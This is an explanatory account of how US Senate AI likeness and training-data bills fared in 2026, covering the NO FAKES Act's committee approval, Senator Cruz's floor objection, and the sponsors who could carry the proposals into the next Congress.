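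Combining the bills also brought together the opponents of each one. Free speech groups objected to the package, and the Kids Online Safety Act had 73 cosponsors but no committee vote in this Congress. The White House also had another possible route to preemption. On 4 June, a bipartisan House proposal associated with Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan included its own three-year limit on state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

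Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Trump at an Oval Office meeting that summer that Blackburn's package had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which retells a Politico report. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, more than the Republicans had. Cruz later explained he didn't know of "a single Democrat supporting this bill".

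That remark appears in PolitiQuote's *I don't see a path that [No Fakes] actually gets to pass*, an automated transcript that inserts the name of the NO FAKES Act, almost certainly by mistake. Democrats had sponsored NO FAKES from the beginning, so Cruz must have meant the larger package.

### The committee vote

S. 4591 moved ahead while those talks continued. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" together and no one records individual votes. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the sponsors said the bill had "advanced unanimously".

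Republicans Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns about the bill in committee, according to Roll Call. Lee worried that it could "inadvertently chill free speech". Padilla thought the revised text was much better but wanted more work on the duties of streaming services, game developers and platforms of different sizes. They let the bill advance, expecting its sponsors to keep negotiating.

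Even so, the bill drew support that the training ban never did. Senator Chris Coons, its lead sponsor, had 15 cosponsors, eight of them Republicans. S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms behind it. YouTube and TikTok endorsed the bill, and SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for it.

Cost probably explains much of the technology companies' support. Large video sites could extend their copyright takedown systems to digital replicas, and the rule on tools would pose little risk to makers of general-purpose AI models. But a training ban would affect the data used to build almost everything an AI company sells.

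The sponsors had also spent nearly three years revising the likeness bill in response to criticism. They narrowed the licenses, exempted libraries and added a way to contest takedowns. The training ban went from a line in an outline to a finished clause in three months, and no committee has examined its effects, including those on spam filters and university research.

On 24 June, S. 4591 went on the Senate's legislative calendar, according to the Free Speech Coalition. This made it eligible for a full Senate vote but didn't guarantee one, because the majority leader largely controls the schedule. The House would also have had to pass the bill. Republican María Elvira Salazar and Democrat Madeleine Dean introduced the companion version there, according to *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), from Salazar's office.

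### Cruz's objection

On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure takes minutes and involves no recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting, as Cruz did on the floor.

He said the bill wasn't ready because of its effect on speech, according to Raw Story. He asked whether it could make people liable for AI-generated pictures and videos like those Trump shares on social media, or for satire from sites such as The Onion. Blackburn answered that the bill posed no threat to free speech and would help stop online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons argued that the Senate had already done the necessary work, including hearings and committee revisions, and called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

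Cruz's examples aren't equally strong. S. 4591 exempts satire and parody, so The Onion would have a good defense. A realistic video of a politician saying something he never said is harder to defend, especially if whoever posts it doesn't make the joke obvious. Coons was right that the bill had been through more scrutiny than most, but in June several committee members had asked for further changes to its speech rules, and the sponsors were now asking the Senate to pass it without debate.

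Cruz's motives are harder to judge. Raw Story presents his objection as part of a feud that began when his 2025 deal with Blackburn on state AI laws collapsed, and reports that he had voted for S. 4591 in committee. But he had raised concerns at that committee meeting, and he had blocked another senator's AI safety bill the day before. He also left room for a compromise, telling Blackburn that he was "happy to work with" her and objected "at least as of now".

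Even after the objection, the majority leader could still have scheduled the bill for debate, and 60 senators could have voted to end that debate. This process takes days of floor time, which the leader also needs for spending bills, nominations and other Senate business. A bill with broad but not urgent support therefore often depends on unanimous consent, and one determined opponent can be enough to delay it.

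### After Blackburn leaves the Senate

Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee on 3 November and takes office in January. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed expires. S. 4591 would then lose its committee approval and its place on the calendar. Its supporters could introduce the same text the next day, but it would need a new number and would normally go through committee again. The deadline matters less for the discussion draft, which never had a number or a committee.

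Supporters of a stalled bill often try to attach it to one that Congress has to pass at the end of the year, commonly the annual defense bill. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a water projects act and a forestry act alongside its military provisions. None of its nine main divisions is named for AI, copyright or likeness, although the last, "Other Matters", is miscellaneous.

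Most of the creator bills have other sponsors who could bring them back:

| Proposal | How far it got | Who could take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Right in voice and likeness (NO FAKES Act) | Approved by a Senate committee; blocked on the floor | Coons in the Senate; Dean and Nathaniel Moran in the House |
| Subpoenas for training records (TRAIN Act) | Introduced in both chambers | Peter Welch, Hawley and Adam Schiff in the Senate; Dean and Moran in the House |
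| Origin labels and consent (COPIED Act) | Introduced in the Senate | Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich |
| Right to sue over data used without consent (S. 2367) | Introduced in the Senate | Hawley and Blumenthal |
| Exclusion of training from fair use (Title XV) | Discussion draft | No obvious successor |

Coons is the natural leader for the likeness bill, but he will need a new Republican partner. Blackburn is leaving, and Thom Tillis, the other Republican among the four original sponsors, didn't run for reelection. Senator Peter Welch could connect the likeness bill, S. 4591, with the TRAIN Act, the bill on training records. He wrote the TRAIN Act and publicly backed S. 4591 in his office's *Welch Calls for Support to Advance Bipartisan "NO FAKES Act"* (2026). In the House, Dean and Moran already support both bills.

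Tennessee will also have a new senator. Blackburn's term runs until January 2031, and state law lets the governor fill a vacant Senate seat by appointment until an election. Nashville's songwriters and labels will presumably ask the appointee to continue her work, but a newcomer won't have her seniority or her history with the bills.

Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a sponsor of the training ban would need either enough votes to override a likely veto or an offer the White House wanted more than its position on fair use. Hawley and Blumenthal have the same problem with S. 2367. The likeness bill needs a smaller compromise, with Cruz and the other senators who want stronger protection for speech.
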